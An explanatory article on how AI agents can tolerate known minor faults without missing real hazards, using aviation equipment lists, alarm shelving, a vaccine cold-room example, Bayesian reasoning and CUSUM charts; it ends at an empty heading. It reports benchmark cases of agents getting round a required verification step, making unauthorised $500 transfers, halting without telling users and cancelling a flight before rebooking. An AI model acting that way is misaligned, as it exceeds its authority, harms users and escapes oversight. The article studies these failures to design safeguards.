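# Teaching AI agents to tolerate known minor faults without masking real hazards

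## What counts as a minor fault, and what an agent can do about it

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task by using software tools to edit files, query databases, read sensors and send messages. At any time, some of those tools and sensors work badly. An agent that stops for every defect gets little done, and people learn to ignore its warnings, but one that never stops will eventually continue when it is dangerous to do so. Builders therefore want agents that work through minor faults and still respond to serious trouble, which is difficult because the two may look exactly the same to the agent.

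For example, a coding agent might merge small changes into an online shop's payment software, running the project's tests before each merge. One test checks that a customer who clicks "pay" twice pays only once, and every few days it fails because the test server answers slowly. The team has traced the problem to the server and told the agent to rerun the test and merge if it passes. One evening the test fails, then passes on the second run, and the agent merges the change. The server was working normally that evening, and the test failed because of a bug in the new change. The bug charges a customer twice when two clicks arrive within a few milliseconds of each other, which happens only on some runs of the test. The agent followed its instructions, and its log looks the same as it does when a slow server causes the failure.

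### Anomalies, faults and hazards

An anomaly is any observation that departs from what the agent expected, so the failed test is an anomaly whether the server or the payment code caused it. Some anomalies come without an error message, because a tool can return bad data and still report success. *When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from tool failures, therefore includes a prompt that tells agents to check each result for missing fields, implausible values and wrong data types.

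A fault is a component or tool that is not working as specified. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the source of the standard vocabulary in computer engineering, describes a chain that starts with a fault. The fault causes an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. The error may grow into a failure, meaning that users receive the wrong service, but many errors never do. An agent usually sees a symptom late in the chain and has to reason back to the fault.

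Finding the cause of a fault is often hard. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and sorted them into 34 types. The most common root causes were data in a form that the receiving program did not accept (28.0%) and changes to outside software packages (21.9%). But weak error handling and sparse logging often hid the cause, which made even simple coding mistakes difficult to diagnose. The sample probably understates the problem because it consists of closed issues and merged fixes, which leaves out faults that nobody managed to trace.

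A hazard is a condition that can lead to serious harm if nobody acts. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to a widely used method of hazard analysis, distinguishes hazards from their causes. Brake failure is a possible cause, while the hazard is a state of the whole system, such as a vehicle too close to an obstacle. A fault can therefore exist without a hazard, as with the slow test server, and a hazard can exist with nothing broken, as when a crew flies a working aircraft into a hillside. An agent that looks only for broken parts will miss hazards like the second. The handbook also defines a hazard by what would happen in the worst surrounding conditions, so a condition that did no harm last time can still be a hazard, such as a release of toxic gas that the wind carried away from a town.

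A known minor fault is one that someone has diagnosed and judged acceptable for a limited time under stated conditions, such as an extra check or a date for the repair. The payment team had done much of this for the slow server. But their instruction to the agent covered an anomaly that other faults could also cause, namely any failure of that test that went away on a second run. The double-charging bug caused the same anomaly, so the agent let it through.

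Masking occurs when a known fault, or the habit of tolerating it, causes the agent to miss a real hazard. Engineers also use the word in an older, more favourable sense, for designs that continuously compensate for faults so that the output stays correct. For example, if three computers vote on every answer, one can fail without anyone downstream noticing. Avižienis and colleagues point out that such a design conceals a loss of redundancy that may be growing and may eventually prove fatal, so practical systems usually pair masking with error detection. The two senses describe a similar mechanism, in which whatever makes a fault harmless also removes the sign that something is wrong.

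### How a fault reaches the agent

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes the harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* adds that the harness decides when to stop. The model writes a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation and writes its next request.

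*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes how, when a tool fails in this loop, the failure reaches the model as one more piece of text in the history. The model can learn more about the fault only by using its other tools. The harness can enforce limits whatever the model concludes, such as capping the number of retries or refusing a payment that lacks an approval. "The agent" therefore means the model and the harness together, and a fix for bad behaviour may belong in either one.

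### Five responses

An agent that meets an anomaly can log it and continue, retry, work around it, escalate, or halt. Each response usually disrupts the task more than the one before it, though escalating with a phone call can sometimes be less disruptive than an elaborate workaround.

Logging a fault and continuing is the right response to most known minor faults when the agent knows the cause, no later step depends on the faulty result, and somebody reads the log.

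Retrying makes sense only if the fault may pass and repeating the action does no harm. Woo and colleagues sort tool errors by what the agent should do next. It should resend the same request if a server is briefly unavailable, correct the request if a field is empty, and stop and tell the user if it is refused for lack of permission. Some errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response.

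Retrying an action is not always safe. If an agent pays an invoice and receives a timeout instead of a confirmation, the payment may well have gone through, and a retry would then pay the invoice twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a small addition to the harness that checks, before any retry, whether the intended result already exists. A retry also gives some information about the fault. Avižienis and colleagues note that if the error comes back, the fault is not intermittent. If the error disappears, its cause may be harmless, or it may be harmful but appear only occasionally, as in the payment software.

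A workaround is a temporary way to continue the task without repairing the fault, for example by using a second search service while the usual one is down. It presupposes that the substitute supplies what the original did and that someone will repair the fault later. Avižienis and colleagues treat a workaround as a stage of maintenance that isolates the fault until someone removes it. An agent that works around a fault without reporting it leaves the removal undone.

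An agent can usually work around a broken component that produces something the task needs, such as a search result, by getting it elsewhere. But if the component exists to stop the task under certain conditions, as an approval step or a virus scan does, the agent should wait and let whoever is responsible for the safeguard decide whether to go on without it. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable test, which allows a replacement route to use different tools only if it meets the original protective conditions before each sensitive step. However, a missing safeguard reaches the model in the same form as any other failed tool. In the simulated tasks of *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 used another tool to get around a required verification step, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that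 the tool for verifying them was missing.

Escalation means handing a decision or a problem to a person, or to another system with more authority. It depends on the recipient being available, knowing enough to act, and answering before the situation gets worse. Its main drawback is that it takes up a person's attention. An agent can report a fault and keep working on the parts of the task that the fault does not affect.

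To halt is to stop the task and bring the system to a safe state, in which it can wait without harm growing. This works only if such a state exists and the agent can reach it. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancelled a traveller's flight, found no suitable replacement, and only then stopped, leaving the traveller without a flight. They should have stopped before cancelling. A halt also has to be visible to the user. The prompt in *When Tools Fail* requires an agent that gives up to report which step failed and why. In 17.8% of the *AgentAbstain* runs in which the agent should have held back, it did so without telling the user. Nothing went wrong in those runs, but the user had no way of knowing there was a problem to solve.

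### False alarms and missed hazards

A false alarm is a warning, escalation or halt when there was no hazard. A missed hazard is a real hazard that the agent did not respond to in time. Developers worry about both. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, includes among unwanted behaviours both checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks and taking actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that poorly calibrated automated monitors of agents may overwhelm the people in charge or let critical failures through.

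With the same evidence, reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose an agent ranks anomalies by how suspicious they look and responds to everything above a certain level. If its builders lower the level, it catches more hazards but also stops for more harmless faults, and raising the level does the reverse. No level can separate a harmless fault from a hazard that looks identical. In the payment software, a rule never to merge after a failed test would have caught the double-charging bug, but it would also have blocked a good change every few days.

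Better evidence can reduce both errors. The agent could have checked how quickly the test server was responding when the test failed. A slow response would have supported the usual explanation and made a merge reasonable. A fast response would have left the failure unexplained and given the agent a reason to call a person that evening, which it would rarely have had on other evenings.

*AgentAbstain* measures both errors together. It consists of 263 pairs of tasks, alike except for one change that makes it right to act in one version and wrong in the other, and an agent scores only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts scores zero, and so does one that always refuses. Across 17 models the average accuracy was 80.6% where the agent should act and 59.1% where it should hold back. The two best models reached nearly the same paired score by different routes:

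| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should hold back | Correct on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |

Gemini tended to act and Claude tended to hold back, but neither was clearly better at telling the versions apart. Developers have released stronger models since. Tool failure is only one of the benchmark's eight kinds of reason to hold back (others include missing information and conflicting instructions), so the averages reflect restraint in general more than tolerance of faults.

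### The cold room

In a simple invented example, an agent monitors a cold room where a hospital stores vaccines, which spoil if they get too warm. One of the temperature sensors, T3, has a known fault that produces a false high reading about twice a day. Real warming, from a failed compressor or an open door, causes the same reading about once in 100 days. The agent can also read a second sensor, T4, nearby.

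The high reading is the anomaly, the defect in T3 is the fault, and warm vaccine is the hazard. All five responses are open to the agent: it can log the reading, read T3 again, rely on T4 for now, call the pharmacist on duty, or put the stock on hold. Only stopping its monitoring would not count as a halt, because the room could keep warming. If the agent calls the pharmacist at every high reading, nearly all of its calls will be false alarms, but if it only logs them, it will eventually mask the hazard by logging real warming too.

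The agent can avoid this choice by comparing T3 with T4. If T3 jumps while T4 stays level, the likely cause is the fault. If both rise, the cause is probably a real change in the room. How far the agent can rely on this comparison depends on how often T4 is wrong and whether a single problem can affect both sensors.

Research on alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to alarms after many that needed no action, is relevant to how the pharmacist will treat the hundredth call. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people gradually accept as normal what the original standard forbade. Her work is relevant to what happens to a faulty sensor that everyone has learned to live with. Research on self-monitoring, in which an agent checks its own actions, results and confidence while it works, is relevant to whether the agent would notice its own lapses.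 *TrajAD* (2026), a study of anomalies in agents' behaviour, describes one such lapse as "unwarranted continuation", which means going on when the task has become impossible or is already done.

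## Listing the faults an agent may tolerate

The payment team told their agent to rerun a failing test and merge if it passed. They gave it no way to check whether the server was actually slow, and no end date for the permission. Aviation regulators have worked out in detail what such a permission should contain. Their minimum equipment list is the most developed formal method for operating a machine with known faults, and much of it applies to software.

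### Minimum equipment lists

An aircraft is certified on the assumption that all its installed equipment works. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains how airlines and other commercial operators may fly with some of that equipment not working. For example, a flight that stays out of icing conditions can do without de-icing equipment, and an aircraft that will not fly at night may not need its landing light. The operator's minimum equipment list names such items. Anything that affects airworthiness and is not on the list must work before the aircraft takes off. The FAA also counts an item as inoperative if it does not consistently work within its approved limits, so an instrument that is right most of the time still needs an entry.

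Every entry has a repair category, which sets the longest time the airline may wait before repairing the item:

| Category | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| A | The interval written in the entry, such as a number of flights or days |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

These are consecutive calendar days, and the day of discovery does not count. If a crew records a category C fault on 26 January, the airline has until the end of 5 February to repair it.

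Many entries also require the airline to compensate for the lost function. An entry marked (M) requires a maintenance procedure before the aircraft operates, such as locking a faulty valve closed. An entry marked (O) requires a change in how people plan or fly the trip. If a satellite navigation unit is out, the flight plan may have to follow the established airways. The conditions must be specific, so the FAA may not approve an entry that allows a fault "if alternate procedures are established and used", because the procedures are left undefined. An acceptable condition for a broken distance-measuring instrument is that the flight stays below about 24,000 feet.

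Airlines base their lists on a master list for each type of aircraft, which a board of engineers and FAA inspectors develops from the manufacturer's proposal. An airline's own list may be stricter than the master list but never laxer, so a crew may not fly with a fault that the board did not allow. Any item the airline leaves off its list must work.

The list applies only until takeoff. If something fails in the air, the crew follows the flight manual and its checklists, and the airline must deal with the fault before the next takeoff. Agents have similar points of no return. Before moving a company's customer records to a new database, an agent should check its list of tolerated faults, and it needs separate instructions for a failure halfway through.

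### Shelved alarms

Chemical plants and oil platforms have a related problem, which is an alarm that keeps sounding for a reason everyone knows. Three documents set the usual practice: the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard adapted from it (IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), known as IEC 62682) and a British guide, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191. The OPC Foundation's *Alarm model*, part of a standard for exchanging data between industrial systems, puts the same ideas into a form that software can use. It distinguishes three ways to keep an alarm off the operator's screen:

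| Kind of suppression | Who sets it | Typical reason | How the alarm returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed by design | The control system | A low-level alarm on a tank that is not in use | The system restores it when the triggering condition ends |
| Out of service | Maintenance staff | Someone is replacing the instrument | Staff put it back in service |
| Shelved | The control-room operator | A nuisance alarm that keeps going off | The time runs out, the alarm clears, or the operator unshelves it |

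Shelving an alarm is the closest match to an agent ignoring a known fault. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) calls shelving a "last resort" for nuisance alarms that better filtering has failed to remove. The directorate wants the system to record who shelved the alarm and why, and suggests also recording how long the shelving should last. Operators may change non-critical alarms themselves but need special authorisation to change critical ones.

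Time limits are easy to build into the software. A plant can set a maximum shelving time in the OPC model, and the system then rejects any longer request. Operators could still get around the maximum by repeatedly extending the period. Rubicon Water's manual *Shelving and Unshelving Alarms in the Alarm List* describes a product that prevents this by counting the maximum from when the operator first shelved the alarm. If a restart erases the record of whether an alarm was shelved, the OPC Foundation requires the system to treat it as unshelved, so lost information leads to an extra alarm instead of a missing one.

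The system still evaluates a shelved alarm, and the operator can still find it on a separate list, whereas a disabled alarm produces nothing. The OPC Foundation recommends that plants never disable alarms. The eCFR's *Control room management*, a US federal rule for pipelines, requires companies to identify at least once a month any safety-related points with inhibited alarms, false alarms, or manual values left in place for longer than the work required.

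Shelving would still be a poor way to handle T3, the faulty sensor in the vaccine cold room. An operator who shelves an alarm for eight hours won't see it go off in that time, even though real warming could be the cause. Shelving changes only what the operator sees, while an aviation entry can also change how people run the machine, and an agent needs permission of that kind. Alarm systems do have two useful features, automatic expiry and a visible list of everything currently silenced.

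### A record the agent can read

Together, the two schemes suggest a short record for each tolerated fault. The entry for T3 might look like this, with 8 °C as the upper limit for the vaccines:

| Field | What it fixes | Entry for T3 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | How the fault appears | T3 jumps above 8 °C from one reading to the next |
| Conditions of validity | What must be true for the entry to apply | T4 works, and its latest reading is less than two minutes old |
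| Compensating measure | The extra check or restriction | Compare T3 with T4 at every event, and call the pharmacist if T4 has risen too |
| Maximum frequency | How often the fault may occur | Six events a day |
| Expiry | When the permission ends | Ten days after the day of discovery |
| Owner | Who must get the fault repaired | The hospital's facilities engineer |
| Excluded combinations | Faults that cancel the entry | Any fault in T4, or in equipment that T3 and T4 share |

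The limit of six is based on the fault's usual rate of about two false readings a day. If the false readings occur independently of one another, more than six will occur on only about one day in 220, so the limit seldom causes a needless call. A limit of three would cause one about once a week. If the sensor deteriorated and began to produce about eight false readings a day, the count would pass six on about two days in three, so the engineer would soon be told. The limit cannot catch a single episode of real warming, so the agent also has to compare the sensors every time.

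The expiry date limits how long the vaccines depend on that comparison. If a real warming happens once per 100 days on average, the chance of at least one is roughly 10% during a ten-day tolerance and about 70% over 120 days, so a measure that is good enough for the shorter period may not be good enough for the longer one.

The harness should handle most of the record. It can count events, check the date and the age of T4's last reading, and cancel the entry when the fault exceeds a limit. The model then has to judge only whether an event matches the signature, which is already hard. If the harness loses its count after a restart, it should follow the OPC rule and treat the fault as not tolerated. The agent also needs direct access to the current record. The FAA requires flight crews to have direct access to the list before takeoff, not by telephone or radio. A summary of the list from earlier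 in a long conversation is an agent's equivalent of a phone call, and it may be out of date.

An entry for the payment team's flaky test would apply only if the server was slow when the test failed, so it would not have covered the double-charging bug.

### Who may add or extend an entry

Anyone who asks the FAA to add an item to a master list has to supply evidence. The applicant must explain what takes over the item's function, how much work its absence adds for the crew, and whether an emergency procedure depends on it. The applicant must also identify the "next most critical failure", the further fault that would matter most given this one. For T3 that is a fault in T4, and an engineer who had to write this down would probably see at once that the entry depends entirely on the second sensor.

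An agent can draft entries, because it sees every occurrence of a fault and can report how often it happens. But a person responsible for the possible harm should approve them. In the cold room, that person is the chief pharmacist, who is responsible for the vaccines, while the facilities engineer is responsible for the repair. In a software company, it might be the lead of the team whose customers would pay twice. Where several teams use the same agent, the company can keep a master list and let each team make its own list stricter. The agent may also suspend an entry whenever something looks wrong, but the harness should prevent it from loosening the rules.

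Aviation separates diagnosis from operation for a similar reason. When a fault appears between the gate and the runway, a crew may record it and carry out certain approved procedures. Only qualified maintenance staff may troubleshoot it to decide which entry fits, unless the FAA has approved another arrangement. A crew that wants to depart might favor a diagnosis that allows it. Agents trained to finish tasks may have a similar bias, as the unverified transfers in *AgentAbstain* suggest.

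Extensions need the same separation. An airline may extend the deadline for a category B or C repair once on its own authority, by no more than the original interval, and it should notify the FAA within 24 hours. Any further extension needs the FAA's agreement, and the FAA can withdraw the privilege from an airline that abuses it. The hospital could copy this by letting the chief pharmacist extend T3's entry once, for up to ten days, and having the system notify someone outside the pharmacy.

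The agent should not be able to extend the entry. Its best argument would be that it has tolerated the fault for ten days and nothing has gone wrong, but its log would look just as reassuring if it had wrongly dismissed a real warming on day six. The expiry date exists to make a person check the sensor and the stock, and if the agent could renew its own permission, nothing would guarantee that check. Repeated renewal by people is also risky, because a temporary exception can slowly become normal.

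A drawback of this rule is that if the entry expires on a Saturday and nobody is available to renew it, the agent will call the pharmacist about every false reading until Monday, which is around four calls. This nuisance is tolerable, and the harness can reduce it by warning the owner two days before the entry expires.

### When two tolerated faults meet

Suppose T4 also develops a fault. Its radio link sometimes drops, and the network then repeats T4's last value, with a fresh time stamp, until someone resets the link the next morning. A different engineer writes an entry for this fault that lets the agent carry on without T4 overnight as long as T3 is still measuring the temperature. Like T3's entry, this one is reasonable if the other sensor works.

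One night, while both entries are active, the compressor fails. T3 jumps above 8 °C. The agent compares it with T4, which still shows 5 °C with a time stamp less than two minutes old, and concludes that T3 has given another false reading. It logs the event and continues while the vaccines warm. The agent has followed both entries correctly, but each entry relied on a sensor whose faults the other allowed the agent to tolerate.

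The T3 entry in the table prevents this by excluding any fault in T4, but only if the harness checks the exclusion against the list of active faults, since T4's own data look healthy. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's equivalent rule for control rooms forbids the system from suppressing an alarm if the decision to do so depends on an unreliable signal. A time limit on each event would also help. In the OPC model, an alarm that has not cleared within a set time can sound again as if it were new, which would have given the agent a reason to call someone that night.

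The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2014), warns in its model preamble for European master lists that the list is unlikely to account for every combination of faults. It makes the airline responsible for considering how the faults interact, how much work they add for the crew, and what else might fail while the aircraft flies with them. The FAA likewise asks airline staff to be aware that a fault in one system can limit what they may tolerate in another.

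Writing out the exclusions by hand soon becomes impractical, because twenty entries form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A harness can identify many of the exclusions automatically if each entry names the components that its fault affects and the components that its compensating measure uses. The harness then blocks two entries from running together when one entry's fault affects a component that the other's measure uses. For example, T3's fault affects T3 and its measure uses T4, while T4's entry has the reverse, so the harness would reject the pair even if nobody had anticipated it.

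This check depends on complete lists of components, and engineers often forget shared ones such as a power supply or a network. It also doesn't detect when the entries together create too much work. Five entries might each require the pharmacist to inspect a refrigerator once an hour. Any one of them is reasonable, but nobody can do all five and serve patients. A person should therefore review the whole list regularly, as airline supervisors review the number of deferred repairs on each aircraft. A cap on the number of active entries would be a crude but useful addition.

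### Faults that nobody has listed

One objection is that a list suits aircraft better than software. An aircraft type has a fixed inventory of parts, and changes to it need approval, whereas software changes every week. Much of that software comes from outside packages, and Shah and colleagues found that changes to these packages are a common cause of agent faults. Any list will be incomplete from the start, and some entries will soon be out of date.

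It is better to keep the entries narrow and decide separately how to handle faults they don't cover. Broader entries, such as "the agent may retry any failed request" or "the agent may rerun any flaky test", cover more faults but also more hazards. The FAA rejects general conditions in aviation for much the same reason.

The cautious default is to escalate any anomaly that matches no entry. A gap in the list then leads to a false alarm, whereas an agent that tolerated unlisted faults could miss a hazard. The false alarms are also useful for a while, because the owners learn about faults they can repair or list. In the cold room, if T3 suddenly reads far too low, the entry for false high readings does not apply, and the agent should call the pharmacist, since freezing can also ruin vaccines.

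If a coding agent that meets dozens of small anomalies in an hour followed the same default, people would soon approve its requests without reading them. Even aviation exempts some items from the strict rule. The FAA allows a separate programme for items that have no effect on safety under any operating conditions, and EASA's examples of such items include galley equipment and reading lamps. The airline still has to repair them, but they do not need entries in the master list.

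Few software components are clearly harmless, because the same tool may serve a trivial task one day and a critical one the next. It is easier to classify the action the agent is about to take. If a coding agent is working on a private copy of the code and a tool behaves oddly, the agent can try another approach, note what happened and continue, because the team can throw the copy away. If it is about to merge the code, send an email or pay an invoice, it should stop at any unlisted anomaly until someone has looked at it. The harness should specify in advance which actions count as reversible, since a model mid-task may be too quick to treat a mistake as reversible.

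This looser default has two weaknesses. First, an agent can carry bad data from a reversible step into an irreversible one. For instance, a faulty tool may silently drop some test results, and the agent may later merge based on the rest. The harness should therefore keep a list of unexplained anomalies and show it to a person before any irreversible step that depends on the affected work. Second, doing nothing can also be irreversible. An agent monitoring a cold room takes no risky action when it logs a strange reading and waits, but if the vaccines spoil, nobody can restore them. For a monitoring agent, the looser default is safe only when someone could still act in time after a wrong decision to wait.

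## Telling a known fault from a new hazard that looks like it

A high reading from T3 can come from its known fault or from real warming. The agent has to judge which one caused each high reading, and knowing about the fault makes real warming easier to miss.

### How a familiar cause hides a rare one

When a symptom has two possible causes, learning that one is present makes the other less likely. Statisticians call this explaining away. Suppose the room really warms about once in 100 days, and a healthy T3 would give a false high reading once in 1,000 days. Ten out of every eleven high readings from a healthy T3 would then be genuine. The faulty T3 gives two false high readings a day, so only about one in 200 is genuine. The agent is therefore right to treat any single high reading from it as weaker evidence of warming than one from a healthy sensor.

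But the room still warms as often as before, once in 100 days, and the genuine readings are now mixed in with many false ones. Masking starts when the agent moves from "T3 is faulty" to "the fault caused this reading". Because it now has an explanation, it stops looking for evidence that would distinguish the fault from real warming. If T4 rises as well, the agent may decide that T4 has begun to drift. It then logs the event as another false reading, which makes the fault look slightly more common, and warming slightly rarer, the next time.

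In 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed, then stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor for more than two hours. The pipe below the valve grew hot, which the plant's emergency procedures listed as a sign of an open valve. But the pipe usually ran hot because one of the valves leaked slightly, so the crew dismissed the reading. A light on the control panel also suggested that the valve had closed, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. The crew cut back the emergency cooling, and the core suffered severe damage.

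### Bayes' rule in the cold room

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift a judgement between two explanations. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of the other:

odds of warming after a check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the check's result if the room is warming, divided by the probability of the same result if T3 is at fault.

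Before any check, the odds that a high T3 reading means real warming are 0.01 to 2, or about 0.5%. Suppose that T4 also rises in 90% of real warmings and, by coincidence, in 2% of T3's false readings. If T4 rises, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, and the probability of warming goes up to about 18%. If T4 stays level, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.98, or about 0.1, and the probability drops to about 0.05%. Counting the events expected in 1,000 days gives the same results:

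| | T4 rises too | T4 stays level | All high T3 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real warming | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| T3 fault | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| Probability of real warming | 18% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

An agent that called the pharmacist only when T4 rose would make 49 calls in 1,000 days instead of 2,010, and would miss one warming in ten.

Even when both sensor readings rise, the fault is more than four times as likely as real warming. An agent that always acted on the most likely cause would therefore log all 2,010 events as faults and miss every real warming. This is a risk with language models because people often ask them for a diagnosis. The agent should use the probability, because whether an 18% chance of real warming justifies a phone call depends on how much worse it is to spoil the vaccines than to make an unnecessary call.

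### What breaks the calculation

The figure of 45 depends on T3 and T4 failing independently. When one event disables several components at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. If both sensors share a power supply and a voltage dip makes both read high, T4 might also read high in 60% of T3's false readings instead of 2%. Agreement between the sensors would then raise the probability of warming only from 0.5% to 0.7%, and the pharmacist would get more than one needless call a day.

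The other direction is more dangerous. Suppose half of all real warmings come from power cuts that stop the compressor and freeze T4's reading at its last value. T4 would then rise in only 45% of warmings. The probability of warming after a level T4 reading would still look negligible, at about 0.28%, but the check would miss 55% of warmings instead of 10%. Builders should therefore ask what share of hazards a check would miss, as well as how likely a hazard is when the check finds nothing.

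A software agent's checks can seem independent but share a source of error. Two search tools may query the same index, and a model reviewing the work of another copy of itself may make the same mistake.

Sometimes the fault itself disables the check. If T4's link has dropped and the network is repeating an old value, T4's reading will stay level whether or not the room is warming. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the probability of warming stays at 0.5%. The agent's log will still include a check of a second sensor, even though that check provided no evidence.

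Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, built a correction for this into a warning system for cars at blind junctions. When microphones pick up what sounds like an approaching vehicle, the system checks whether the cameras can see one. If they can't, it compares three explanations: a hidden vehicle, a visible vehicle that the cameras missed, and a stray sound. The calculation includes the rate at which the cameras miss vehicles in the current conditions, so an empty picture counts for less as the cameras get worse. In recordings from real junctions, the system warned of vehicles an average of 1.7 seconds before they came into view. It matched the detection rate of an earlier acoustic method with 42% fewer false alarms. But the part that recognises vehicle sounds did not transfer well to a new junction. Xu and Sankar also point out that heavy rain can dirty the lens and raise the background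 noise together, which is again a common cause. A harness could apply the same correction to T4 by tracking how often it drops out and giving its readings less weight when it does.

The base rate may also be wrong. If "once in 100 days" comes from a single warming in the last 100 days, the true rate could plausibly be as high as once in 18 days. If both sensors agreed on a reading, the chance of warming would then be 56% instead of 18%. A room is also more likely to warm during a delivery, when the door stands open, than in the middle of the night. And if the agent has logged real warmings as faults, a rate calculated from its records will be too low. The hospital needs a separate source for the base rate, such as readings that staff take at each delivery from temperature recorders packed with the vaccines.

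The calculation covers only the listed causes. If T3 and T4 both swung between 2 °C and 15 °C every few seconds, neither warming nor T3's usual fault would explain the readings well. Bayes' rule would still divide the probability between them, and one would get the larger share. The agent should treat an observation that is improbable under every listed cause as an unlisted anomaly, even if one cause fits better than the others.

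### Noticing that a known fault has changed

When an engineer accepts a fault, the judgement applies to the fault as it was that day. If the fault later seems more frequent, it may have a new cause, or real hazards may be getting counted as the fault.

The simplest test is a daily limit. If false readings occur independently at an average of two a day, the number in a day follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly n events is e⁻² × 2ⁿ / n!. Subtracting the total probability of zero to six events from one leaves about 0.45% for seven or more, which is why T3's entry sets its limit at six. If the readings aren't independent, for example because humid afternoons cause several at once, days with many false readings will be more common than the formula predicts. An engineer can check for this by comparing the variance of the daily counts in the log with their mean, since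 the two are about equal in a Poisson distribution.

A daily limit is slow to reveal moderate changes. If the rate doubled to four a day, the count would pass six only about once in nine days, by which time T3's entry would nearly have expired. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method from factory quality control that adds up small excesses from one day to the next. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a manual for statistical software, recommends it for small shifts and gradual drift. The formula is:

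Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of false readings on day t, and k is an allowance that the harness subtracts each day. The sum starts at zero and cannot go below it, and the harness raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit, h. k is usually halfway between the normal level and the level worth catching, and SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL* expresses it in standard deviations. For a rise from two false readings a day to four, k is 3. If h is 5, daily counts of 4, 3, 5, 4 and 5 take the sum to 1, 1, 3, 4 and 6, so the harness raises the alarm on the fifth day, although no single day went over the daily limit.

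The choice of h trades delay against false alarms. As SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM* notes, a lower limit detects a small shift sooner but gives more false alarms. For T3, with independent false readings and a sum that starts at zero, the average number of days until an alarm would be roughly:

| True rate of false readings | Daily limit of six | CUSUM, h = 5 | CUSUM, h = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a day (no change, so a false alarm) | 220 | 190 | 890 |
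| 3 a day | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 a day | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 a day | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

With h at 5, the CUSUM detects a doubling nearly twice as fast as the daily limit, at a similar rate of false alarms. Raising h to 7 makes false alarms nearly five times rarer but delays detection of a doubling by about two days. The daily limit detects a sudden jump just as well and is easier to explain to a pharmacist, so a harness might well run both. The normal rate of two a day has to stay fixed, because if the harness kept updating it from recent data, it would rise along with the fault.

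Too few false readings can also be a warning. At two a day, the probability of three days without one is only about 0.25%. T3 may have recovered, but it may also be stuck at a normal value, in which case it would not register real warming.

### Which checks to run first

A check is worth running if it is quick, harmless, and likely to give different results for the fault and the hazard. The order below suits most agents, though it will vary with their tools.

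The first check should use an independent source, because the fault cannot affect it. In the cold room, that source is T4. In the payment example, the agent could immediately run the failing test on the previous version of the code, on the same server. If the old version fails too, the server is probably to blame. The source has to show the outcome itself, which the light at Three Mile Island did not. Agents face the same problem when a tool returns "success" after accepting a request but before completing it.

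The next check is a retry, which is easy to do but varies a great deal in value. Suppose 5% of T3's false readings persist for two minutes, compared with 98% of real warmings. If T4 has risen, a second high reading from T3 raises the probability of warming from 18% to about 82%. The agent may multiply the two checks' likelihood ratios in this way only if the checks do not tend to fail together.

In the payment software, a retry is almost useless for telling the double-charging bug from a slow server, yet the team's whole procedure depended on it. If the bug makes the test fail on one run in ten, a rerun will pass 90% of the time, compared with perhaps 95% after a failure caused by a slow server. The team would need 29 clean runs in a row to bring the chance of missing such a bug below 5%.

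The agent can often check timing from the existing log. T3's false readings jump suddenly from one reading to the next, whereas a room full of cold stock usually warms over several minutes. The agent should also check what happened just before the anomaly, since a delivery, a power cut or a change the agent itself just made makes a new cause more likely.

Severity can help distinguish a known fault from a new hazard if someone has recorded how severe the known fault usually is. At Three Mile Island, the pipe below the leaking valve normally ran at around 200 °F. During the accident it reached 285 °F, but the crew had learned to expect it to run hot. A recorded normal range would have made the difference harder to dismiss. A reading within the normal range is weaker evidence that only the known fault is present, because a new hazard may start small.

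The last check, for accompanying symptoms, takes longer because the agent has to gather them from several places. A failed compressor would change the cold room's power use, and an open door would trip the door switch. In the Three Mile Island control room, one gauge appeared to show that the reactor had plenty of water while the pressure kept falling, a combination that the crew had never seen and that a leaky valve and a hot pipe could not explain. But more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the Commission found that the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

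A language model can read many logs quickly, but it can also write a plausible explanation that fits all of them. Before the agent looks for further symptoms, the harness could require it to list symptoms the known fault would not produce. If the agent later observed one of these, that would be evidence against the known fault as the explanation.

### Models that took the internet for a simulation

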